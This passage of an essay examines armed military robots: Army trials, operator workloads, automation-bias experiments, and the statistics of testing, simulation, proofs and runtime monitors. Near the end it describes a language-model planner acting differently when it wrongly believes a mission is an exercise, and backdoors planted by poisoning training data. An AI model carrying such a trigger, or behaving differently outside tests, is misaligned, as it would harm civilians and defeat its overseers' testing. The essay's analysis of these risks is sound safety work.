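Some of the relevant facts do not appear in the image. In 2026 a strike hit a school, and US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes the error to ageing databases and a missed note that the building was a school. A recogniser could have outlined the building perfectly without identifying it as a school.

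### Comparing machines with frightened soldiers

Soldiers also misidentify targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost, according to Trabucco and Heller. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear all impair judgement in combat. Gunners who expect to see the enemy are more likely to take an unknown vehicle for a hostile one. In experiments, people who had the chance to use a gun were also more likely to perceive a gun in someone else's hands.

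The roboticist Ron Arkin argues that machines could do better than human soldiers. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire and keep gathering information even if waiting gets it destroyed. It does not get angry, tired or hungry. It may also have better sensors, combine information from more sources, and avoid the human habit of ignoring evidence that contradicts expectations. However, the Air Force program's misplaced confidence suggests that machines have a fault similar to that habit.

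The friendly-fire figures are less damning than they look because they are shares of losses, not error rates. If the enemy destroys very few tanks, even rare mistakes by one's own side will account for most of the losses. The figures don't measure how often gunners who looked at a friendly tank mistook it for an enemy. A member of the Maven team made equally loose claims for machines, telling Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken" one friendly-fire shot in 2011 and that a machine can't be worse than a human. In tests, though, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Those analysts were presumably not under fire, so the result doesn't show how Maven would compare with frightened infantry.

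Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of machines and soldiers, and they propose one. Researchers would list the separate judgements that a legal rule requires and measure how well machines and soldiers make each one now. They would then estimate how far both could improve and identify the situations in which each does better. In the example of the women with sickles, researchers would score judgements about clothing, insignia, tools and activity separately.

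A fair study comparing soldiers with machines would have to show both the same scenes, with the same time to decide and a realistic share of combatants. The soldiers would need to be tired and under pressure, and some people in the scenes would need to be surrendering, wounded or trying to deceive the observer. The study would need to count missed combatants separately from civilians wrongly flagged as combatants, since a machine could look safer simply by flagging fewer people.

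The study would also need a remote operator as a third participant. Much of Arkin's case depends on nobody dying when a robot waits too long, which is also true of a robot under human control. The operators who held their fire when the cardboard sign appeared were in no danger from the men in the trench. An autonomous robot therefore has to outperform a person watching through its cameras from somewhere safe, at least while the communications link holds.

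## Exercises and laboratory studies with human operators

Remote operators are safe only if they can stay far from the enemy, and in US Army trials they often could not. At Fort Irwin in California in early 2024, soldiers had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of their robots on open ground to keep the radio link. The limit could shrink to 500 metres among trees or buildings. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* (2024) quotes a general's warning that control vehicles this close could be within range of cannon and anti-tank missiles.

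The Army learned this by putting soldiers and robots together in the field, where practical faults emerge that nobody had planned to look for. Laboratory studies can measure more precisely how people respond to a machine's advice, but most don't include a robot.

### Five weeks at Fort Carson

The Fort Irwin trial was part of the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, which was meant to give armoured units uncrewed scouts and escorts. The programme's first big experiment with soldiers was at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. The platoon had four robots, all old M113 troop carriers with new electronics. Two modified Bradley fighting vehicles carried the operators, and two ordinary Bradleys carried half a dozen scouts. According to Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020), the soldiers trained for two weeks, spent a week firing the robots' weapons and then manoeuvred with the robots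 for another two weeks. General Ross Coffman, who led the work, was probably referring to this experiment when he described a "platoon of robots" that trained with soldiers every day for six weeks in CSET's *Soldiers getting constant practice with new robotic vehicles*.

The soldiers said they needed about 30 minutes to learn the controls. They also found faults that the engineers had missed. The robots had no microphones, so the operators couldn't hear an engine straining or branches breaking nearby. They couldn't feel a slope either, and one officer suggested an artificial horizon to warn them when a robot was about to tip over.

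The robots could steer around rocks and tree stumps but couldn't tell a shallow puddle from a deep hole full of water. Their target-recognition software worked well only when they stood still, because the sights bounced too much when the robots moved. In a trial in Europe earlier that year, one of the Army's robots had carried supplies three kilometres to a command post without human help. But at Fort Carson, an officer described the robots' ability to find their own way between points on a map as "very limited".

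*Heavy robotic combat vehicles put to test in the Colorado mountains* (Defense News, 2020) reports that Coffman called the experiment "100 percent successful" because its purpose was to learn. By that standard, an experiment that found only faults would also be a success. The Army also tried to disrupt the radio links. Coffman said the radios could switch to another band automatically, but did not say how often the links failed.

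### How many people a robot needs

Each robot at Fort Carson needed two operators, one to drive and one to handle the gun and sensors. The operators also had to send reports and coordinate casualty evacuation. The Army therefore considered putting an experienced sergeant in charge of each pair of crews, which would have meant five people for two robots. At Fort Irwin in early 2024, five soldiers controlled two robots, four as operators and one as the driver of the operators' vehicle.

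Later in 2024, the Pilot-24 exercise began with two control vehicles for four robots. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that the soldiers found they needed a third control vehicle to work effectively and to use different radio networks. If each vehicle still held five people, the third put five more soldiers near the front, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024).

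| Arrangement | People | Robots | People per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson, 2020, operators only | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Fort Carson, with the proposed sergeants | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Fort Irwin, early 2024, with the driver | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Pilot-24, if each control vehicle held five | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Army goal for 2035, as stated in 2020 | 1 | 12 | 0.08 |

Only some of these rows include drivers or supervisors, so part of the rise comes from differences in who was counted. But there is no sign that the Army was moving towards its goal.

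One reason was that the robots kept needing help with driving. In 2024 the Army's own driving software took a convoy of trucks along Saudi highways. It treated speed bumps and bridges as obstacles, so the trucks stopped or dropped out of robotic mode. The Army planned to build the combat robots' software around the same package, according to Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024). In November 2024 Major General Glenn Dean, who oversaw the Army's ground combat programmes, called the technology "not that great" and said that soldiers had to step in a lot (Minadeo, 2024, *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*).

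Even brief interventions add up when one person has many robots. Suppose each of $n$ robots needs help for a share $q$ of the time, at random and independently of the others. The chance that at least two need help at a given moment is

$$1-(1-q)^n-nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

If each robot needs help 5 per cent of the time ($q$ = 0.05), the chance that at least two need it at once is 0.25 per cent for two robots but about 12 per cent for twelve. The twelve robots would need only 60 per cent of the operator's time in total, yet at least one would often have to wait. Real operators might do worse, because a smokescreen or a jammer could make all twelve need help at once.

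A satellite link could let operators sit further back, but Dean was concerned about delays of more than 250 milliseconds. At 20 miles an hour, a robot travels 2.2 metres in 250 milliseconds. The operator reacts to an old picture and may steer too hard to compensate, and a shot may hit something other than the target.

The Army halted the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in May 2025, after picking Textron's vehicle as the winner. An Army source told Breaking Defense that the service did not want to rely on one supplier and pay almost $3 million per vehicle (Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*). By August the Army had started a successor with a limit of $650,000 per vehicle, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

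### Breaching exercises in Louisiana and Morocco

More recent exercises have given robots one of the infantry's most dangerous jobs, opening a path through the wire and mines in front of a defended position. In April 2026 a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division practised this at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Two small drones, launched from a larger one, simulated an attack on the enemy's jammers. Five waves of five drones followed, some to attack bunkers, vehicles and soldiers and others to drop smoke. Two ground vehicles then brought up 28-pound explosive charges to clear the obstacles for the infantry. *Preparing for the future fight* (Welch, 2026) quotes the brigade's commander as saying that the machines "absolutely did what we asked". It does not report how many machines were lost or how many attempts failed.

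African Lion, the largest annual exercise of US Africa Command, included a similar attack. The 2026 exercise ran from 20 April to 8 May in four African countries, with more than 5,600 people from over 40 nations, according to the Army's caption to a video by Spence (2026), *B-roll*. On 4 May a company of the 173rd Airborne Brigade rehearsed a counterattack at Cap Draa in southern Morocco. In an attack of this type, one vehicle made by the Seattle company Overland AI provided covering fire with a machine gun while another cleared barbed wire with an explosive line charge. In a separate defensive exercise, a single vehicle laid munitions to block an enemy advance (Overland AI, 2026).

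CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that the operator chose a destination on a laptop and the vehicle drove itself there, but a person fired the machine gun remotely. In the Army's closing account, DVIDS's *Historic African Lion 26 concludes* (2026), a sergeant major refers to "autonomous fire support platforms". The phrase fits the driving but could easily mislead readers into thinking the vehicle also fired on its own.

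Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri, who led the brigade's innovation team, told CBS News that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one exercise. He was estimating how many soldiers no longer had to go forward, and his figure does not include the operators, mechanics and company staff the robots needed.

African Lion was also a sales demonstration. More than 30 American companies or other industry partners took part, and CBS News reported that the contractors were competing for military contracts. Overland AI's chief executive called the exercise an ideal place to "showcase" the vehicle. Manufacturers are due to test equipment alongside the troops again in 2027, according to *African Lion devient aussi un banc d'essai pour l'industrie de défense américaine* (2026).

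A demonstration can still provide evidence. The vehicles drove themselves in a desert and worked with live explosives. The Robotic Combat Vehicle trials suggest this would have been difficult a few years earlier. Overland AI also says soldiers could assign tasks to more than one vehicle after a few hours' training. If so, the 2024 ratios may already be out of date for driving. But none of these accounts reports how often an operator had to take over or mentions an attempt to jam the ground vehicles.

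### When people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's answers despite good evidence that they are reliable.

Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification played a part in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system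 had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's actual reliability. How far a person should follow the machine also depends on the person's own skill. Suppose someone has to decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile and is right with probability $p$. A machine that is right with probability $a$ gives the other answer. If their errors are independent, then

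$$P(\text{machine right}\mid\text{they disagree})=\frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p)+p(1-a)}$$

When a person and a machine disagree, the machine is right more than half the time only if its accuracy, $a$, is greater than the person's, $p$. A person who is right 77 per cent of the time should therefore overrule a machine that is right 60 per cent of the time, because the machine will be right in only 31 per cent of their disagreements. A person who is right 52 per cent of the time should follow the same machine, because it will be right in 58 per cent of their disagreements.

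Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

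Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The estimate for those with the most background is less certain, because three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background, which runs from 0 to 1.

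People also switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This suggests that operators may rely on a machine more when they are less able to check it. But switching is not in itself automation bias, because some of the AI's advice was right.

The follow-up study by Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. The cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the comparison group. The study's tables give rates of 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the comparison group, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but the ratio is similar.

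The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was not. For the public, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be one reason.

The cadets may also have switched answers less often because they were better at the task, whatever they thought of AI. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the public were right 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The public also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, whereas the cadets answered in 2025.

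The cadets' response to the adviser's description is harder to interpret as good calibration. Describing the adviser as "extensively tested" made them switch almost twice as often, even though it was no more accurate than the other adviser, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random. Outside the laboratory, it would be reasonable to trust such a label only if the testing was good.

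Neither experiment covered most of an operator's job. The participants looked at one still picture at a time and had no radio to answer or vehicle to steer. Except in the control rounds, they always received advice, so the studies could not measure how often people overlook something because the machine has not reported it. An operator watching for the Marines who hid under a cardboard box would have faced that problem.

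### Intervening too much

Soldiers in the field can also supervise their robots too closely. In experiments run by DARPA and the Army, soldiers tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots, which slowed their reactions and limited their tactics (Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*). This may have been algorithm aversion, but if the robots needed close supervision, the soldiers were right to provide it.

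In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual mission with a robot. Several said that human control was important but should not increase their workload by making them approve many of the robot's actions. In response, the researchers added a limit on communication to their next design. Eight people's opinions can't establish how much control is enough, but each additional request for approval does leave operators less time to consider the important ones.

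*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) provides some evidence from 16 search-and-rescue missions with real, unarmed robots. It describes ways experienced operators can improve a team's results by intervening. The operators knew the general kind of course and where objects might be hidden, so part of their advantage may have come from knowledge the robots lacked. Soldiers who know the local ground might have the same advantage, but a newly arrived unit would not.

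No published experiment appears to have varied the number of armed robots per operator and counted wrong shots and missed threats. Without one, an army can find out how many robots a person can keep moving, but not how many they can safely supervise in a fight.

### What operators have to learn

Claims that soldiers can learn to use a robot in 30 minutes or a few hours refer to learning the controls. Good controls do help. DefenseScoop's *'The simpler, the better'* reports that operators in the Robotic Combat Vehicle experiments preferred a plain laptop, keyboard and mouse to elaborate controllers resembling a racing car's steering wheel.

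Learning to fight with the robot takes longer. Training for Pilot-24 included miles of driving by remote control and in automated convoys, gunnery, and work over long-range radio networks (Gourley, *Robotic readiness*, 2024). Drone operators at African Lion took a ten-day course that covered electronic warfare, vehicle identification and camouflage. They had to pass tests in emergency procedures and finished with four days of flying (EIN Presswire, *Inaugural drone academics held in Morocco during African Lion 26*, 2026).

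Operators need to know what their robot can't do. At Fort Carson, for example, a crew had to know that the robot couldn't judge the depth of a puddle and that its target recognition was unreliable while it was moving. The second fault is more dangerous because an operator will notice when the robot drives into a hole but gets no sign when it misses a target.

Operators need practice with failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A robot that performs perfectly throughout training could therefore leave its operators badly prepared. Instructors could insert false detections and remove real ones, then check whether the operators notice.

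The robot could also display its reasons to help an operator spot mistakes, but explanations don't always improve judgement. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which the best designs made people check the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An article in War on the Rocks argues that training should focus on operators' instincts instead of their reasoning. That makes sense when there is no time to read an explanation, but operators would have to develop those instincts through practice that included the robot's mistakes.

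Operators may have only seconds to intervene. A robot moving at 20 miles an hour reaches a ditch 45 metres ahead in about five seconds. A satellite delay of 250 milliseconds takes up only a twentieth of that time, but an operator who spends three seconds looking at another robot's screen loses more than half of it, and the robot also needs time to brake. Operators therefore have to practise with the number of robots they will control in combat, because someone who can rescue a robot when controlling it alone may not be able to do so when controlling four.

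Daniel Yurkovich, a US Marine Corps major, has proposed that users should help to train the robot. In February 2020 he ran an experiment with 40 Marines, nearly all in the last weeks of infantry school, comparing a robot whose behaviour the Marines had shaped in a simulation game with a preprogrammed one (C4ISRNET's *This is my Marine Corps robot*). He argues that helping to train a robot builds trust in it, according to Government Executive (2020). But greater trust is useful only if the robot is reliable, and people may trust a machine too much if they helped to train it. A better test would be whether the Marines who had helped to train the robot could predict its mistakes more accurately than the others.

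### Whether the machines train their commanders

Hamilton's claim that AI troops "will have to train their commanders" holds up well in one respect. The Army planned on two control vehicles for four robots but learned from using the robots that it needed three. Soldiers discovered only in the field that the robots needed microphones. Hamilton thinks armies should put robot units on test ranges where they can operate continuously, and the Fort Carson experiment was a small step in that direction.

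But the lessons from the trials were mostly about radios, sensors and crew sizes. The robots had no complex learned "personality" for a commander to get to know, so the trials did not test the more unusual part of the claim. Hamilton compares commanding robots to the work of generals, who could judge their soldiers' state of mind and might even know when a soldier was lying to them. Robots offer fewer such clues. The Air Force's targeting program, for instance, gave no sign that its confidence was far too high.

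General experience with AI doesn't seem to be enough either. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers more often than those with almost none. The survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that experience caused the difference, but the result is a reason to doubt that a little exposure to AI will make commanders better judges.

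Wargames can give commanders practice in planning. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. But the vehicles in such a game follow its rules, so players can't discover behavior that the designers did not know about.

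An army could test Hamilton's claim directly by asking commanders to make predictions. Before each of $N$ exercises, the commander would state the probability $f_i$ that the robot will complete its task. The result $o_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average squared error, known as the Brier score, is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If commanders learn to forecast better by working with the robots, their scores should fall as they gain experience, and fall further than those of people who have only read the manual.

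The same test would show how much of that knowledge still holds after a software update. The Army released major updates to its driving software about every six months, and an Army representative told Gourley that robots should keep learning continuously. Ethan Stump of the Army Research Laboratory, quoted by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), imagines robots that adapt to their squad's tactics while the squad learns about the robots. If commanders' predictions get much worse after each update, the Army will have to update its robots less often or retrain the commanders every time.

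## What testing before fielding can establish

Before commanders can get to know a robot, an army has to decide whether it is fit to field. The obvious method is to test the robot many times and count its failures. This works well for common faults, such as getting stuck, but measuring rare and serious ones, such as shooting the wrong person, takes more trials than most armies could run.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. A sentry gun could meet a specification to fire only at people carrying rifles and still shoot a farmer who carries one to guard his cattle.

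### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a robot fails in each trial with an unknown probability $p$, and the trials are independent. It then gets through $n$ trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out every value of $p$ that would have made such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value left is the 95 per cent upper bound:

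$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Thirty clean trials therefore leave room for a failure rate of almost 10 per cent, and 300 leave room for 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

clean trials. If the robot fails once along the way, the total rises to about 4,740, because the tester now has to make "one failure or none" an unlikely result for a bad robot. The humanoid Omni, which failed once in 70 attempts at obstacles, could by this reasoning have a true failure rate of up to 6.6 per cent on similar obstacles.

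A robot can exceed the standard and still be likely to fail the test. One that fails on average once in 2,000 trials is twice as reliable as the standard requires, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to fail only about once in 28,000 trials.

The model for this kind of calculation is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock. There are 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much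 more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to establish how their injury rate compares.

Kalra and Paddock could use the record of human drivers as a benchmark. No such record exists for soldiers' decisions to fire, so an army has to choose an acceptable failure rate. Even a rate of one failure in 1,000 would have meant about 31 failures in October 2026 if each of the 31,398 missions that Ukraine's ground robots completed that month had involved one autonomous decision to fire.

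One objection is that testers always know something about how a machine was built. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a system-safety mailing list, proposes asking how much the driving adds to the confidence the developers had already justified. Suppose engineers suspect a fault that would make a robot fail in 1 per cent of trials, and are sure that without it the robot would practically never fail. If they start out thinking the fault is as likely as not, 300 trials without a failure reduce its probability to 4.7 per cent. If careful design had already reduced the probability to 10 per cent, the same trials reduce it to 0.5 per cent. This reasoning is more realistic, but the answer depends on how well the engineers judged their own work.

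### Why a battle is not another trial

The formulas also assume that the trials come from the same conditions as later use, which an army can't ensure because the battles haven't happened yet. If there is smoke in 1 per cent of the trials but in 30 per cent of the fighting, only about 30 of the 2,995 trials will have taken place in smoke. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate in smoke of 9.5 per cent. Failures in smoke alone would then bring the failure rate in battle to nearly 3 per cent, almost 30 times the limit that the testers thought they had shown.

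Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the robot does much the same thing each time a scenario is repeated, they have 3,000 results but not much more than 30 independent pieces of evidence. Running 100 identical robots over one course has the same weakness.

Then there is the enemy. Let $p_c$ be the failure rate in condition $c$ and $w_c$ the share of encounters in which that condition occurs. Trials estimate an average, but an enemy who has found the robot's worst condition will create it on purpose:

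$$\sum_c w_c\,p_c\quad\text{becomes}\quad\max_c\,p_c$$

The Go program KataGo played very well on average but still lost 97 per cent of its games to an opponent that had found its flaw. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of 50 conditions, testers would need about 150,000 trials without a failure. They would also have to choose the right 50 conditions, and they would probably not have thought to include a Marine hiding under a cardboard box.

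Each new software version has its own failure rate, so strictly speaking, testers must restart the count of clean trials from zero after every update. The US Army has updated its driving software about every six months, so testers would have to complete about 16 clean trials a day to finish before the next version arrived. If a new version arrived every day, as the one-day retraining that DARPA reports for RACER would allow, they would need to complete one every 29 seconds.

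Testers rerun old scenarios and write new ones that focus on what changed. This works fairly well for hand-written software, because engineers can often trace which parts of the program a change affects, but retraining may adjust parameters throughout a neural network. A policy that has learned to cross mud may have become worse at crossing snow, and engineers can't discover that by reading the code.

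### Simulation and the search for failures

A simulator can run thousands of trials at once, so 2,995 is no longer a large number. What the results prove depends on the simulator:

$$P(\text{fails in reality})\le P(\text{fails in simulation})+P(\text{passes in simulation, fails in reality})$$

Running more simulated trials improves the estimate of the first term on the right but gives no information about the second. To learn about the second term, engineers have to validate the simulator by running the same trials in simulation and in the real world. They compare outcomes and intermediate measurements, such as how far the wheels slip or how long the vehicle takes to stop.

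Testers who rely on counting alone again need 2,995 paired trials without a wrong pass to show that the simulator wrongly passes the robot in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. They can manage with fewer only if they have other reasons to trust the simulator, such as careful measurements of friction, and only for the range of conditions they measured. The G1 humanoid, which crossed gaps almost perfectly in simulation but mostly failed in reality, shows the risk of trusting a simulator without such evidence. For the enemy's behaviour, testers have nothing comparable to measure in advance.

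GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has recommended that Pentagon policy require repeated rounds of testing and the use of digital twins. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a machine that engineers keep updating with data from the real one. These updates would help the twin account for worn parts and changed terrain, provided that the robot's data reaches the engineers. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

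Simulators are probably more useful for finding failures than for counting them. A fault that appears in one condition out of 100,000 has only a 3 per cent chance of turning up in 3,000 random trials. A search program does better by measuring how close each simulated run came to failure and adjusting the conditions to bring the next one closer. The opponent that learned to topple the four-legged ANYmal was also a way of finding failures.

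A failure found this way proves that a fault exists once engineers have reproduced it on the physical robot. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this program, limited to the moves its designers allowed, found no failure in the time it had. The experiments with learned attackers showed that a retrained policy can still lose to an opponent that uses a new move.

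A search for failures also does not give a failure rate, because it is designed to test the system in bad conditions. Testers can correct for this by weighting each failure by how often its conditions occur in use. They can estimate those frequencies from traffic data for a car, but would mostly be guessing for a war.

### Proofs and monitors

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. Engineers write down a property mathematically, and a program proves that a component $f$ has it for every input $x$ in a defined set $X$:

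$$\forall x\in X:\ \varphi\big(f(x)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the required property, for example that a motor command never exceeds a certain value. The proof covers inputs that nobody would have thought to test, and if its assumptions hold, the component never violates $\varphi$. The assumptions are that $X$ includes every input the component will receive, that $\varphi$ is what the engineers really want, and that the hardware runs the program correctly.

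Formal verification works best on small, hand-written components. Tools can also prove some narrow properties of learned networks, such as that no slight change in brightness will alter the label on a particular picture. But nobody can define a civilian in terms of pixels, so the most important property of a recogniser, that it identifies civilians correctly, cannot be stated in a form that can be proved.

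A runtime monitor is a separate, simple program that runs during the mission, checks what the complicated learned program is about to do, and substitutes a safe action if the check fails. Engineers can then verify only the monitor and the fallback, and leave the learned program unproved. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires behaviour of this kind. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

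The system then needs a safe action to take. A car can usually pull over, but a ground robot that stops near the front becomes an easy target, and a gun that holds its fire may leave the soldiers behind it exposed. The Department of Defense acknowledges this in its definition of failure. Under that definition, reducing failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so a gun that never fires would not qualify.

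### A sentry that must not fire outside a boundary

Consider a machine gun on a fixed mount that guards a strip of ground and must never fire outside it. A learned recogniser proposes targets and a controller turns the gun. Between them and the firing circuit sits a small hand-written program, the gate. It passes on a command to fire only if the measured bearing of the gun, $\hat\theta$, lies within the permitted arc, less a margin $m$ on each side:

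$$\text{fire}\ \Rightarrow\ \theta_{\min}+m\le\hat\theta\le\theta_{\max}-m$$

The gate has few inputs and no learned parts, so engineers can prove this for every possible input, including any nonsense that the recogniser might produce. So far they have proved something about a measurement. To extend it to the direction of the bullets, they need a margin that covers the largest possible errors:

$$m\ge e+s+\omega\tau$$

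The margin is the sum of the bearing sensor's error $e$, the spread of the shots $s$, and the angle the gun can turn between the check and the shot, which is its top turning speed $\omega$ times the delay $\tau$. With invented but plausible values of 0.5 degrees for $e$, 0.2 degrees for $s$, 60 degrees a second for $\omega$ and 0.01 seconds for $\tau$, the margin is 1.3 degrees. At 800 metres, that excludes about 18 metres of ground on each side.

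If a nearby explosion twists the mount by 5 degrees, the whole arc moves by 70 metres at that range, even though the gate still works as the engineers proved it would. A monitor can guard against this by comparing the bearing with fixed landmarks in a camera image and holding fire when the two don't match. An enemy could then stop the gun from firing by hiding the landmarks in smoke. Steel stops on the turret would protect against software faults, but they would twist with the mount.

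How far a bullet travels is harder to control than its direction. A heavy machine gun's bullets can travel several kilometres, and some ricochet. The boundary therefore needs a hill behind its far edge, or the army has to keep people out of the ground beyond it.

None of this protects a civilian who walks into the strip. Whether the gun shoots only people it may lawfully shoot depends on the recogniser, which testers must again assess by running trials and counting the results.

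| Property | Best available support | Main remaining assumption | After retraining the recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command to fire when the measured bearing is outside the arc | Formal proof | The hardware runs the gate correctly | Still holds |
| No shot in a direction outside the arc | Proof, margin, landmark monitor | Errors stay within measured limits | Still holds |
| No bullet lands beyond the far edge | Choice of site | The hill stops every bullet | Still holds |
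| No shot at a civilian inside the strip | Upper bound from trials | The trials resemble real use | Needs new trials |
| No homes or schools inside the strip | Human check of current information | The information is up to date | Unaffected, but needs regular checks |

As the last column shows, keeping the gate separate lets engineers retrain the recogniser every week without redoing the proof, as long as they leave the gate and its timing alone. A mobile robot loses some of this advantage. It has to track its own position as well as where its gun points, and if the enemy jams satellite positioning, its position estimate may drift by more than any reasonable margin.

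### Putting the evidence into one argument

An army that has a proof for the gate, monitor tests, simulations and a few hundred field trials still has to judge them together. Engineers do this with a written assurance case, which starts with a general claim, such as "this sentry is safe to use at this site", and divides it into narrower claims until each is narrow enough to check against specific evidence. A reviewer can then see which claims lack evidence, though the document adds no new evidence.

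The conclusion of a long argument can also be less certain than any of the claims it depends on. If ten claims must all be true and each has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 10 per cent.

DARPA's ASIMOV programme is trying to do something similar for ethics. According to DARPA (2024), its seven contractors are developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme builds no weapons and writes no control software. It is planned to last 24 months, in two phases (Keller, *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said nobody knew whether it was possible.

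The most detailed proposal comes from Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Its assurance case starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically, breaks that claim down into the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI, and breaks those down into claims that a simulator can check. In their example, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy inside its permitted zone, with a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi nearby. The simulator generates many variants of the scene and records what the drone senses, how it interprets the context and whether it attacks.

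The result is a readiness level for each principle. Level 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and level 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum, and optional letters mark extra abilities, such as taking additional care to spare civilians.

Arkin and colleagues describe work in progress and report no results. The division into checkable claims is useful because somebody has to state what evidence would support each one. The numerical scores are harder to defend, because it isn't clear what being 20 per cent better than the legal minimum would mean, and a commander might take a high score as a reason to stop worrying. The scores also depend on simulated behaviour, so they need a validated simulator.

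### Behaviour that trials may not reveal

All these methods assume that a system behaves in use as it did in the test. The assumption can fail if a system mistakes a real mission for an exercise, or if someone has tampered with its training data.

Operators can tell a large language model that plans missions, like the one in Scout AI's trial, that it is in an exercise. Armies often train with real vehicles against simulated enemies, so the message may be true at first and later become false. If nobody corrected the message before a live mission, the planner could treat people as targets that didn't matter.

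The problem doesn't arise for a driving policy that turns camera images into steering commands, because it receives no such message. Where a language model does the planning, the sentry's gate is a good precaution because it works the same way whatever the planner infers about its surroundings.

Tampering can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Someone can plant one by poisoning the training data with examples that teach the behaviour.

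Clean trials provide almost no protection against this. If a share $t$ of the trials happens to contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of $n$ trials contains it is

$$1-(1-t)^n$$

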